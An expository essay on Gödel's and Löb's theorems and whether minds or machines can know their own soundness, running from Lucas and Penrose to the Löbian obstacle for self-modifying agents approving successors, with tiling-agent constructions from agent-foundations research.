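If an agent's beliefs are exactly the theorems of one consistent formal system T, then by Löb's theorem it cannot believe the whole soundness schema for T, or even the arithmetical sentence stating that T is consistent. The conclusion that no intelligent agent can know its own soundness also requires that every agent's beliefs form such a system and that proof is the only route to knowledge. Mathematicians look like counterexamples, since most of them are confident that their methods of proof are sound. J. R. Lucas accepted that people have this knowledge, but concluded that people are not machines.

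### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and of initial assumptions, so whatever it produces as true corresponds to a theorem of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, this system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person can see that the sentence is true.
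4. Therefore no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

Lucas compares the debate to a game in which his opponent moves first by specifying a machine. The opponent can respond to defeat by adding the machine's Gödel sentence as an axiom, or even a rule that generates Gödel sentences forever. Lucas is correct that the improved machine always has a new Gödel sentence of its own.

The mistake is in step 3. Unless a person knows that a given system T is consistent, she can establish only "if T is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true", which T proves too. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to Ernest Nagel and James Newman's earlier version of the argument. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, adds that this is what we should expect if a sound formal system captured human reasoning. That system would prove the conditional, but not its own consistency. It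 might also be as complicated as the brain, so it would be no surprise if people could not tell whether it was consistent.

Judging consistency can be as hard as any problem in mathematics. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) gives the example of PA with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an extra axiom. Given that PA is sound, this system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and in 2018 nobody knew whether it was. A machine that proved the hypothesis would not refute Lucas, because he allows that machines may do most arithmetic far better than people and claims only that each consistent machine has a sentence it cannot produce as true. But anyone who could tell of every formal system whether it was consistent could also tell of every computation whether it would run forever, which no machine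 can do. An argument that starts by crediting people with that ability therefore assumes that they are not machines.

Lucas concedes that there is no absolute proof of a machine's consistency and that we can call a machine consistent only "provided we are". He then argues informally that we may call ourselves consistent. Putnam had suggested to him that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas replies that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system would produce any statement. He adds that people can, in a sense, decide to be consistent by resolving to withdraw one side of any contradiction they find.

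This is a fair description of how people reason, but someone determined to remove contradictions may still miss some. Gottlob Frege would surely have corrected any contradiction he noticed in his axioms for arithmetic, yet they were inconsistent from the start, as Bertrand Russell discovered. And even if Lucas knew that he was consistent, he could infer that machine M was consistent only if he knew that M reasoned as he did. He can conclude that if he is M, then M's Gödel sentence is true. But as Benacerraf pointed out, he may be M and be unable to find this out.

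C. H. Whiteley's reply to Lucas, also called *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), includes the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas could consistently assert it, it would be false. Everybody else can apparently see that it is true and can say so without contradiction. By Lucas's reasoning, other people's minds can therefore do something that his cannot, but nobody would conclude that he alone is a machine. The comparison is not exact, because Whiteley's sentence resembles the liar sentence and may have no definite truth value, whereas a Gödel sentence is an ordinary statement about numbers. Whiteley's example still makes step 4 look doubtful, because a reasoner may be unable to assert a sentence simply because the sentence is about that reasoner. Whiteley was objecting to settling the matter by "a kind of logical conjuring-trick", not defending the view that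 people are machines.

### Penrose's two arguments

Roger Penrose applied similar reasoning to the methods that mathematicians share, first in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he carefully stated his conclusion that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. If they knew it was sound, they would also know that its Gödel sentence was true, but the algorithm would not produce that sentence. Chalmers accepts this. But mathematicians might be using a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound.

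Penrose tries to exclude this by treating the algorithm as a set of axioms and rules. He argues that mathematicians would not rely on a rule they found dubious, so they could approve each axiom and rule in turn and conclude that the whole system was sound. Chalmers objects that the algorithm might be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes a statement and eventually answers yes or no. Some set of axioms and rules would give the same answers, but a single rule might be as complicated as the whole simulation, and nobody could judge its validity by inspecting it.

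In his reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) grants that such an algorithm is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. It would have to handle mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, an ability that made no difference to the survival of our remote ancestors. He suggests that natural selection instead favoured a general capacity for understanding. That is plausible, but it counts against algorithms only if no algorithm can produce general understanding, which is the point in dispute.

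*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a more ingenious argument, which does not require the mathematician to recognise any particular system as sound by examining it:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all the methods of proof available to me.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the added axiom "F captures my methods". Then F′ is sound too.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
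4. I worked this out from the assumption that F captures my methods. Since F′ includes both my methods and that assumption, F′ should prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. By Gödel's theorem it does not. So F does not capture my methods after all.

Chalmers locates the error in the assumption that I know my methods are sound. Let Bφ mean that I believe φ with complete certainty, and suppose that B satisfies the three conditions on □ in the proof of Löb's theorem. In particular, if I am certain of something, I am certain that I am certain of it. If I am also certain that I am consistent, then I am certain of B⊥ → ⊥, and the proof of Löb's theorem, with B in place of □, leads me to ⊥. The derivation doesn't assume that I am a machine, so certainty about my own consistency is enough to produce a contradiction even without the supposition that Penrose blames, which is that F captures my methods.

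Penrose answers that his argument concerns only statements that some computation never halts. He imagines an oracle that correctly judges every such statement, which no program could do. The oracle can privately trust itself without contradiction because the problematic sentence about its own beliefs is not a statement of this kind, so the oracle never has to judge it. This is a good reply to the suggestion that self-trust is always inconsistent. But for a mathematician who is a program, "my program never outputs a contradiction" is itself a statement that some computation never halts. The oracle avoids this problem because it is not a program, and the example gives no reason to think that people avoid it in the same way.

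The second argument also requires an unusual notion of truth that applies to sentences about truth. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, formalises the argument in a system called DTK and finds it invalid there. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* replies that the two steps Koellner rejects become legitimate if one interprets the formulas as statements of arithmetic, but it still finds the argument partly inconclusive. A follow-up, *A note on Gödel's first disjunct formalised in DTK system* (2024), concludes that, under certain conditions, human mathematical knowledge differs from the theorems of any formal system, though it allows that the formal system might prove more than humans can.

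### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion. Suppose an ideal human mathematician, with unlimited time and memory, could only ever prove true sentences, and some formal system T proves exactly the sentences she could. Then T is sound, so it is consistent, and the sentence stating its consistency is true. T does not prove this sentence, so the mathematician cannot prove it either. She also cannot prove its negation, because the negation is false. So either no formal system matches the ideal mathematician, or there are truths of arithmetic that no human could ever prove, or both. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no such unprovable truths exist, but he claimed to have proved only that at least one of the two alternatives holds.

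Koellner examines this reasoning in a formal system called EAT, which combines PA with principles about truth and about what the ideal mathematician can prove. Write Kφ for "she can prove φ". The principles are that she can prove every truth of pure logic, that she can draw conclusions from what she has proved, that Kφ → φ, and that Kφ → KKφ. EAT also credits her with knowing these principles. They are generous assumptions, which Koellner grants in order to give Lucas and Penrose the best chance of success. EAT proves Gödel's disjunction, but it leaves open whether she is a machine:

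| Claim about the ideal mathematician | Consistent with EAT? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Some program produces exactly the arithmetical sentences she can prove | Yes | William Reinhardt |
| She knows that some program does so | Yes | Timothy Carlson |
| She knows of a particular program that it does so | No | Reinhardt |

These results make Benacerraf's suggestion precise. They also bear on whether an agent can know its own soundness. In EAT, the ideal mathematician knows, for each φ, that if she can prove φ then φ is true. By Carlson's theorem, she can consistently know all this while being a program and knowing that she is some program.

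She avoids the argument from Löb's theorem because K, like the word "necessarily", attaches to a sentence directly and not to the sentence's code number. The diagonal lemma therefore does not supply a sentence stating that she cannot prove it. If she learned which program she was, "I can prove φ" would become equivalent to an arithmetical statement about that program, and the lemma would apply. A machine that could read and correctly identify its own code would therefore have to give up at least one of EAT's principles, most naturally its certainty that everything it can prove is true.

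### Adding axioms on trust

Mathematicians who accept Peano arithmetic (PA) usually also accept that PA is consistent, although PA does not prove it. They can add PA's consistency as an axiom, accept that the enlarged system is consistent too, add that as a further axiom, and so on. If anything about human reasoning goes beyond a fixed formal system, this practice is the best candidate. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing investigated how much can be proved by extending a system in this way.

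Let T0 be PA, and let each later system add the axiom that the one before it is consistent. Ordinals continue the numbering past the finite stages, with ω as the first stage after all of them and ω+1 as the next. Tω combines the axioms of all the finite stages, and Tω+1 adds the axiom that Tω is consistent. Stating this axiom requires a program that lists the axioms of Tω. Many programs can do this, and each gives a different notation for the same ordinal.

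Now let π be any true statement of the form "every number has property P", where a machine can check any given number for P. Fermat's last theorem can take this form. Turing proved that for some notation for ω+1, the system Tω+1 proves π. It seems that trusting one's own consistency a little beyond infinitely many times would settle every question of this kind. In outline, the proof works like this:

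1. The program that lists the axioms of Tω also tests the numbers 0, 1, 2, ... for P. As long as every number passes, it lists the axioms of the finite stages in the normal way.
2. If a number fails, the program adds the axioms of a system that asserts its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, that system is inconsistent.
3. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if π is false, then Tω, as this program lists it, is inconsistent".
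4. Tω+1 has the axiom that Tω, as this program lists it, is consistent. So Tω+1 proves π.

Since π is true, no number fails, and the program lists exactly the right axioms. But nobody can know this without already knowing π. Turing wrote that the theorem was "of no value" because anyone who used it to prove Fermat's last theorem would be assuming Fermat's theorem when accepting the notation.

Georg Kreisel later found a simpler way to hide a truth, explained in *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (Beklemishev and Pakhomov, 2024). He arranged the whole numbers in their usual order up to the first number that lacks P, and in reverse order after it. If 3 were the first failure, the arrangement would be 0, 1, 2, 3, ..., 6, 5, 4, and one could move backwards from 4 to 5 to 6 and so on forever. If π is true, no number lacks P, so this is just the usual order, in which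 every backward path stops. One must therefore know π to know that every backward path stops. Logicians recognise many notations as natural, including the one behind Gentzen's consistency proof for PA, but nobody has found a general definition that admits these and excludes tricks like this one.

Solomon Feferman extended Turing's result in 1962. At each stage he added uniform reflection, a soundness principle stronger than consistency, which states that for every formula φ(x), if the system proves φ of a number, then φ is true of that number. With these axioms, every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof along some notation. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives new proofs and describes the result as essentially negative, because it means that the number of stages does not measure a sentence's strength. No single notation could yield even all the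 true statements of the form "every number has P", because a program could then list the theorems of a consistent system that proves them all, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Some endless paths through the notations do yield every truth of arithmetic, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that these paths are extremely hard to define, so they are far beyond what any program can compute.

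This weakens Lucas's claim that a mind can always outdo a machine. To keep outdoing it, a person has to recognise which programs are genuine notations for ordinals. No program can recognise all of them, and nobody has shown that people can. Turing assigned the task to intuition, by which he meant spontaneous judgments that are "often but by no means invariably correct". The rest of the work in his ordinal logics is mechanical.

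### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

According to the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts a theory T is thereby committed to some statements that T does not prove, such as T's consistency or soundness. Penrose relies on a version of this thesis when he writes that believing a system's conclusions entails believing that the system is sound.

T already proves each individual instance of its own soundness. For any particular number p, it proves "if p is the code of a proof of φ, then φ". If p is not the code of such a proof, T proves that it isn't, and the conditional follows. If p is the code of such a proof, T proves φ by that very proof. But T generally does not prove the single statement that covers every p at once. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) discusses two principles that close this gap. Roughly, the first is that one's commitments stay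 the same when one replaces the axioms with others that are verifiably equivalent, and the second is that someone who can verify that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms is committed to "φ(x) for every x". Together they commit anyone who accepts T to uniform reflection for T.

The philosopher Walter Dean criticised the thesis in 2015, objecting that some people accept a theory for reasons that do not extend to its soundness. Daniel Isaacson, for example, holds that PA contains exactly those arithmetical truths that we can perceive from our grasp of the natural numbers alone. On this view, someone could accept PA but think that establishing its consistency requires further ideas.

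Whether the thesis is true depends on what "accept" means. If it means believing that all the theorems of T are true, then T's consistency follows, but that is already a belief about T that T cannot express. If it means being ready to believe each theorem after seeing a proof, then accepting T doesn't require believing that T is consistent. A machine that only worked through the proofs of T would accept T in this weaker sense. A person who accepts T in the stronger sense has not derived its soundness from T, and if they add that soundness to T as an assumption, they will not have a proof in the enlarged system that it is sound either.

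### Weaver's objection to fixed limits

If an agent can step beyond its axioms, any fixed account of what it will accept is also open to doubt. Weaver (2005) states the general problem in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*. Suppose we could show that a rational agent would accept every statement in a set S. The agent should then be able to see this too, and assert that S is consistent. So S does not contain everything the agent would accept.

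Weaver disputes a claim about predicativism, the view that mathematicians should build sets up from below, using only what they have already constructed. Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently concluded that a predicativist can justify every ordinal below the one called Γ0, but not Γ0 itself. The ordinals γ1, γ2, γ3, ... approach Γ0, and the predicativist gets from each to the next by essentially the same argument. Weaver finds it hard to believe that someone who understands mathematical induction could take every step but fail to see that the steps work for all n. That insight would be enough for the predicativist to reach Γ0.

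The objection is persuasive against an account that the agent could work out for itself, but Weaver allows for exceptions. A finitist, who does not accept infinite sets, may not recognise S as a legitimate object. The agent's language may be unable to express the consistency of S. Or the agent may see that it would accept each statement in S and still be unable to accept them all at once, though Weaver doubts that any plausible set of beliefs would have this effect. (In a later paper, *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver proposed a system that affirms its own soundness in a weaker sense than truth.)

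A simpler exception is that other people may know something about the agent that it cannot discover by reasoning alone. Suppose a neuroscientist correctly identifies a program that produces all of a mathematician's judgments about arithmetic. The mathematician may be unable to discover this by doing mathematics. If the neuroscientist tells her, and she trusts both the report and her own past judgments, she can conclude that the program is consistent. This is not a contradiction because, as Chalmers observes about learning such facts from outside, she has used more than the original program's resources. Weaver's objection therefore supports the last row of the table above, that an agent cannot fully trust its reasoning and also know exactly which program it is, but it does not show that no such program exists.

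### What mathematicians do without a proof

Mathematicians have good reasons to believe that PA is consistent. The axioms seem plainly true of the numbers we count with, Gentzen proved them consistent, and nobody has derived a contradiction in more than a century of use. Only Gentzen's argument is a proof, and it cannot be carried out in PA. People extend their axioms on such grounds and accept some risk of error.

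A machine could do the same. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested one that would adopt unproved statements as axioms and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas objects that this machine might adopt the negation of a Gödel sentence, and that its rules for choosing axioms would define a new formal system with its own Gödel sentence. But people can adopt false axioms too. And if the machine sometimes withdraws axioms, the beliefs it keeps forever need not be the theorems of any formal system, because there may be no program that lists exactly the beliefs that will survive. If it never withdraws any, it has a Gödel sentence that it will never prove, but this does not stop it from improving its axioms later.

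An agent that wants to know that its own reasoning is sound can therefore pursue this goal much as mathematicians do. It can search for contradictions, adopt new axioms for good reasons and use a stronger system to prove its present one consistent. If the agent is consistent, it will never arrive at a formal system that contains enough arithmetic and proves its own soundness, but human mathematicians have not arrived at one either. Most of their work fits within the standard axioms of set theory, which they rely on every day even though these axioms do not prove their own consistency unless they are inconsistent.

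## Building a successor that reasons as strongly as its maker

An agent can do a great deal without proving that its own reasoning is sound, but the missing proof matters more when it has to decide whether to hand its work to another agent that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff analysed this decision in their 2013 paper on tiling agents, which approve of successors built to the same design. They used an idealised setting with a deterministic world, where agents reason in a formal system T that can describe that world and act only on proofs.

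### The Löbian obstacle

The parent is the agent that builds the successor. It performs an act b only if T proves Good(b), the statement that b will either achieve the goal or leave things undisturbed. The rule allows the second outcome because a successor may never find anything useful to do, and this alone should not stop the parent from building it.

The successor follows the same rule and uses the same system T. The parent now reasons as follows:

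1. By reading the successor's program, the parent proves that the successor acts only on proofs. In other words, for every b, if the successor does b, then □Good(b).
2. To approve of the successor, the parent has to prove that for every b, if the successor does b, then Good(b).
3. To get from the first statement to the second, the parent needs □Good(b) → Good(b) for every act b that it cannot rule out in some other way.
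4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Good(b) → Good(b) only if T proves Good(b).

So the parent can approve the successor only if T already proves that every act the successor might perform is good, and no successor with the power to do harm meets this condition.

Suppose the parent wants the numbers stored in two memory registers to add up to 8 and multiply to 12. The numbers 2 and 6 would work, but 3 and 5 would not, because they multiply to 15, so the parent has to prove that its successor will not write 3 and 5. All the parent knows is that the successor would write them only if T proved that 3 × 5 = 12. T disproves this equation, so the parent has to show that T does not also prove it. That amounts to showing that T is consistent, which T cannot do unless it is inconsistent.

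The problem remains even if the successor considers only this one pair. Suppose its program searches through all the proofs in T for a proof that 3 × 5 = 12, and writes 3 and 5 if it finds one. If T is consistent, the program will search forever and never write to the registers. But the parent cannot prove this, so it is not allowed to build the successor.

The difficulty exists even without a change of agent. Weaver points out that a machine considering a change to its own code cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound. A parent that required proof of its own soundness before continuing unchanged would not get it either.

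### Ever weaker successors

The parent can approve of a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T0 be PA, and let T1 be T0 plus uniform reflection for T0, the principle that whatever T0 proves of a number is true of it. A parent that uses T1 can then infer that every act its successor proves good in T0 is good. But the successor cannot build another agent that uses T0, because it would need T1 to do so.

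Each successor in such a chain proves strictly less than its maker. Whenever the successor's system proves φ, the maker's system can verify the proof and infer φ, so the maker's system proves everything the successor's does. It also proves that the successor's system is consistent, which the successor's system does not prove.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes the parent's task as proving that the successor's system is consistent. This would be enough for the two registers, because a consistent system with basic arithmetic cannot prove a wrong answer for 3 × 5, but it is not enough in general. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, and a parent whose axioms include the consistency of PA can prove that it is. Suppose a successor that uses this system has the goal of starting a program that will eventually stop. It can prove that a program searching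 for a contradiction in PA will stop, so it may start that program, which in fact runs forever. The parent therefore needs the successor's system to be sound, at least about whatever the successor acts on.

Starting from a stronger system makes the chain longer but not endless. Suppose each later system adds uniform reflection for the one before, and Tω combines all the finite stages. A parent that uses Tω can approve of a successor that uses Tn for any finite n, but it has to pick a particular n, and the chain then has at most n more steps to T0. A parent that uses Tω+1 can build a successor that uses Tω, which then faces the same choice. The chain ends no matter which ordinal it starts from, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. An agent at T0 can still build successors that use only some of the axioms of PA, but none as strong as PA.

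Goodstein's theorem depends on the same fact about ordinals. To build a Goodstein sequence, write a number in base 2, exponents included, change every 2 to a 3, and subtract 1. Then write the result in base 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Here is the sequence that starts from 3:

| Base | Term, written in that base | The same with ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 = 2 + 1 | ω + 1 |
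| 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

The terms of a Goodstein sequence can grow enormously before they shrink. For the sequence that starts at 4, the number of steps needed to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits. But the ordinals in the last column always go down, so every sequence ends. The last column also describes a possible chain of successors, in which an agent that uses Tω+1 builds one that uses Tω, which builds one that uses T3, and so on down to T0.

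The theorem also shows what an agent can lose when its successor uses a weaker theory. PA does not prove the theorem, but it does prove that every case of it is provable in PA, and the theorem then follows in T1 by uniform reflection for PA. A parent that uses T1 could therefore switch on a machine meant to reach 0 from any starting number, while its successor, using PA, would have to leave the machine off.

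### Two repairs that fail

The diagonal lemma makes it possible to define an endless list of systems U0, U1, U2, ..., in which each Un consists of PA plus the soundness schema for Un+1. An agent that used U0 could build one that used U1, which could build one that used U2, and so on with no last stage, and no agent would use a system weaker than PA. But every system on the list is inconsistent. To prove this, let I be the sentence "every system on the list is inconsistent".

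1. Suppose PA proves I. Each Un contains PA, so Un proves I too, and therefore proves that Un+1 is inconsistent.
2. One of the axioms of Un is "if Un+1 proves ⊥, then ⊥", which means that Un+1 is consistent. So Un is inconsistent.
3. This holds for every n, so I is true.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if PA proves I, then I". By Löb's theorem, PA proves I.

Since PA is sound, I is true. An agent that used any of these systems could prove that every act was good, so its rule would allow it to do anything.

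Another idea is to relax the standard for acting. Call an act acceptable if it is good, or if T proves that it is acceptable. This seems to let the parent rely on its successor's judgment, because an act that T proves acceptable is then acceptable by definition. But T can prove this consequence of the definition for every act, and by Löb's theorem it follows that T proves every act acceptable, including writing 3 and 5 in the registers. (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did find ways to build endless chains of agents without contradiction, though at a cost.)

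### The Vingean principle

The parent could avoid the obstacle by working out exactly what its successor will do. Suppose the successor tries pairs of numbers in a fixed order and writes the first pair it proves correct within a million steps. The parent can run the same search, find that the successor will write 2 and 6, and check that these numbers have the right sum and product. It then knows that the act will be good without inferring this from the existence of a proof in T.

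Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not accept this as a general solution. They require that a parent be able to approve of a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. They call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that if a parent could check what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be any smarter than the parent. A parent that has already found 2 and 6, for example, could write them down itself without building a successor. The argument is slightly too strong, though, since a successor that only carries out its parent's decisions may still be useful if it is faster or works somewhere the parent cannot go.

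The parent may still prove general statements about its successor's acts, such as that all of them have a certain property. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the rule that a parent should talk about these acts only inside quantifiers, so the parent may not rely on a list of them.

Without the principle, it is easy to prove that agents approve of their later selves. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. Assuming that only the agent's outward behaviour affects how well it does, they prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decisions to trust. They also think it unrealistic for a powerful agent to choose all its responses in advance.

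### From a technical obstacle to a general limit

The Löbian obstacle depends on several assumptions. Suppose T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, parent and successor act only on proofs in T, and the parent knows only one thing about its successor's acts, that T will have proved them good. Then the parent cannot prove that those acts will be good, unless T proves that every act the successor could perform is good. If T is sound, everything the successor does will still be good, but the parent cannot prove this in advance.

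Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took the difficulty as evidence that nobody yet understood how a self-modifying agent should reason, even with unlimited computing power. They did not claim that it would prevent anyone from building AI, or that a realistic AI would work like their agents. Yudkowsky was interested in proofs because small risks add up. If each of a million self-modifications had an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the agent's goals, the agent would have only about a 37% chance of keeping its goals through all of them. Proofs from true axioms don't add a new risk of this kind at every step. Soares and Fallenstein likewise present the obstacle as an open technical problem of how agents can become highly confident in others that reason in similar ways.

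It is also unclear how far the obstacle extends beyond agents that require proof. Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the difficulties carry over to early attempts to combine logic with probability. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Both claims may be right, since some ways of assigning probabilities could reproduce the problem while others avoid it.

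Some accounts make the obstacle sound much more general. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, lists Löb's theorem among the obstacles to software that repeatedly improves itself and gets better at doing so. He writes that knowing one's own soundness is "necessary to verify that modified versions of the program are still consistent" with the original goal of getting smarter. His claim is about verification, and he does not conclude from the theorem alone that self-improvement is impossible.

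But the claim is too strong even for verification. A program can prove that a faster multiplication routine always gives the same answers as its current one, then switch to it. That proof is about multiplication, and the program can find it and act on it without proving that its own reasoning is sound.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. The system is a stack of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which each level can change the rules of the level below. Every change must come with a proof that it only extends the existing behaviour, and a small trusted program checks the proof before the change takes effect. The system accepted a change that made a number followed by other numbers mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical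 result. People accept the soundness of the proof checker from outside the system, so the modified program does not have to prove it.

Yampolskiy also sketches an argument, which doesn't rely on Löb's theorem, that no program can deliberately make itself more capable. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of solving the problem, so the original program could solve it after all, which contradicts the assumption. He concludes informally that an agent able to produce a more intelligent one would already be just as capable.

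The argument uses "can solve" in two senses. The program cannot solve the problem with its present methods, but it can solve it by first acquiring better ones. The same reasoning would imply that nobody can learn to swim, because anyone able to learn would already be able to swim.

Another argument in the survey is Mahoney's proof that the information in the nth version of a self-improving program grows at most in proportion to log n. This is because the first version and the number n together determine the nth version, and writing n down takes only about log n digits. But a program's information content is a poor measure of what it can do. A short program containing the rules of chess and a search procedure can play perfectly, given enough time and memory.

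Yampolskiy also considers it an obstacle that an agent cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff start from much the same observation but treat it as a condition that any method for approving successors must meet.

Hibbard argues instead that the obstacle need not arise. He estimates that the universe can have no more than 2 to the power 10<sup>124</sup> different states over the next trillion years. An agent can therefore reason about its successor in a theory with a finite domain. Such a theory is consistent, and a mechanical procedure can settle every question in it, so Gödel's theorems do not apply.

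This removes the logical barrier but may leave the parent with more work than it can do. To rule out a mistake about 3 × 5, it might have to check every proof that would fit in its successor's memory. Hibbard acknowledges that an agent may lack the resources for the decision procedure and fail to find the proofs it needs. He also doubts that agents should rely on proof, since any proof about the physical world depends on assumptions about how likely different observations are and whether the agent's memory is reliable.

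### The makers of Deep Blue

People have built machines that outperform their makers, and had good reason to expect that they would. Horgan's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* recounts how IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by four games to two in February 1996. Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch by 3.5 to 2.5. Its engineers could not have predicted all of its moves, because anyone who could do that could have played as well as Deep Blue. According to Arbital, they still had a "well-justified but abstract belief" that it was trying to win, based on how it searched through possible continuations of the game.

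They also had evidence that it would play well. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu, who started as a hardware designer, recalls finding that "speed matters" in computer chess. Deep Thought, an earlier machine by Hsu and Murray Campbell, had been the first computer to beat a grandmaster in regular tournament play, according to AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today*. Campbell was an accomplished player, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*, but neither he nor Hsu was a match for Kasparov. The defeat in 1996 showed that the team could not be sure of beating the world champion, but it gave them no reason to doubt that the machine played better than they did.

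Deep Blue, which played chess better than the engineers who built it, is a clear counterexample to the claim that a maker must already be as capable as its product. One could reply that the engineers were able to play at Deep Blue's level all along, by building it and copying its moves. But in that sense of "able", the claim doesn't rule out building a machine that thinks better than its maker.

The Deep Blue example is less decisive against the Löbian obstacle, because the engineers had no proof that Deep Blue would play well. Deep Blue also played only chess and did not build successors. A closer comparison is a mathematician who relies on a colleague's theorem before reading the proof. They use the same methods, and she infers that the theorem is true from the fact that her colleague proved it. The parent cannot justify this inference in T. The mathematician makes it because such proofs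 have usually been correct, and she is occasionally wrong. A parent that accepted this kind of evidence could build its successor too, but it would no longer act only on proofs.

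## How an agent can trust a successor of equal strength

A parent that acts only on proofs in a formal system T cannot approve of a successor that does the same, because it cannot infer in general that an act is good if T proves it good. Some workarounds keep proof but change the formal system or what the parent has to conclude. Others replace proof with probability. All of them have drawbacks, some much easier to accept than others.

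### An endless chain of theories

In the failed list U0, U1, U2, ..., each system asserted the soundness of the next, and this made all of them inconsistent. In the 2013 paper on tiling, Herreshoff attached a condition to each assertion, which lets agents use it but blocks the contradiction. Let ZF be the usual axioms of set theory, and let ψ(n) be the statement that no number up to n is the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF. The system Vn consists of PA plus this axiom for every sentence φ:

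ψ(n) → (if Vn+1 proves φ, then φ)

A machine can check ψ(n) for any particular n by going through the numbers up to n. So if ZF is consistent, PA proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. Vn can then drop the condition and use the soundness schema for Vn+1. A parent that uses V0 can approve of a successor that uses V1, which can approve of one that uses V2, and so on without end. None of these systems is weaker than PA.

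But PA does not prove "ψ(n) for every n", because that statement means that ZF is consistent. This gap keeps the systems consistent, but it also makes them prove something false. Let J be the sentence "every system on the list proves that ZF is inconsistent".

1. Suppose PA proves J. Each Vn contains PA, so Vn proves that Vn+1 proves that ZF is inconsistent.
2. Now reason in Vn, and suppose that ZF is consistent. Then ψ(n) holds, so whatever Vn+1 proves is true, and ZF is inconsistent after all. Vn therefore proves that ZF is inconsistent.
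3. This works for every n, so J is true. PA can carry out the same reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves J, then J". By Löb's theorem, PA proves J.

Since PA is sound, every system on the list proves that ZF is inconsistent, a claim hardly any mathematician believes. In effect, each system proves the false statement that the conditions eventually fail and the chain of trust ends.

The systems are still consistent if ZF is. ZF can prove that if ZF were inconsistent, V0 would be consistent, because from some n onwards the extra axioms would add nothing, and each earlier system would add only a true claim about the next. If V0 contained a contradiction, ZF could verify it and so prove that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF can prove this only if it is inconsistent.

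Like the successor that believed PA to be inconsistent, an agent that uses V0 may start an endless search for a contradiction in ZF, expecting the search to end. But if V0 proves that a program will never do a certain thing, then the program never does it, by an argument like the one for consistency. A parent that only wants to prevent bad events can therefore rely on the chain.

### Safety for κ more steps

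The same paper contains a construction by Fallenstein in which parent and successor use exactly the same system. It adds to PA a symbol κ (kappa), which stands for an unspecified whole number. The system Tκ then has this axiom for every formula φ(κ):

κ > 0 → (if Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1))

An agent may act only if Tκ proves that its act will keep the world safe for κ more steps. A parent can now approve of a successor with the same rule:

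1. By reading the successor's program, the parent proves that the successor will act only if Tκ proves the act safe for κ more steps.
2. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to show. If κ is greater than 0, the axiom implies that the successor's act will be safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. The parent checks that building the successor does no harm during the present step. One step and κ − 1 steps make κ steps, so the parent has met its own rule.

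The system avoids Löb's theorem because a proof of φ(κ) lets it conclude only the weaker φ(κ − 1). The two are identical for a sentence that doesn't mention κ, such as a contradiction, so Tκ proves "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". Tκ does not prove that κ > 0, so it does not prove its own consistency.

We can also show from outside the system that the agents are safe. If κ is 0, the new axioms are vacuously true, so every theorem of Tκ is true. If κ is 1, the new axioms are true as long as the theorems are true when κ is 0, which we have just shown. By induction, every theorem is true for every value of κ. So if an agent has proved that an act is safe for κ more steps, the act is safe for any number of steps.

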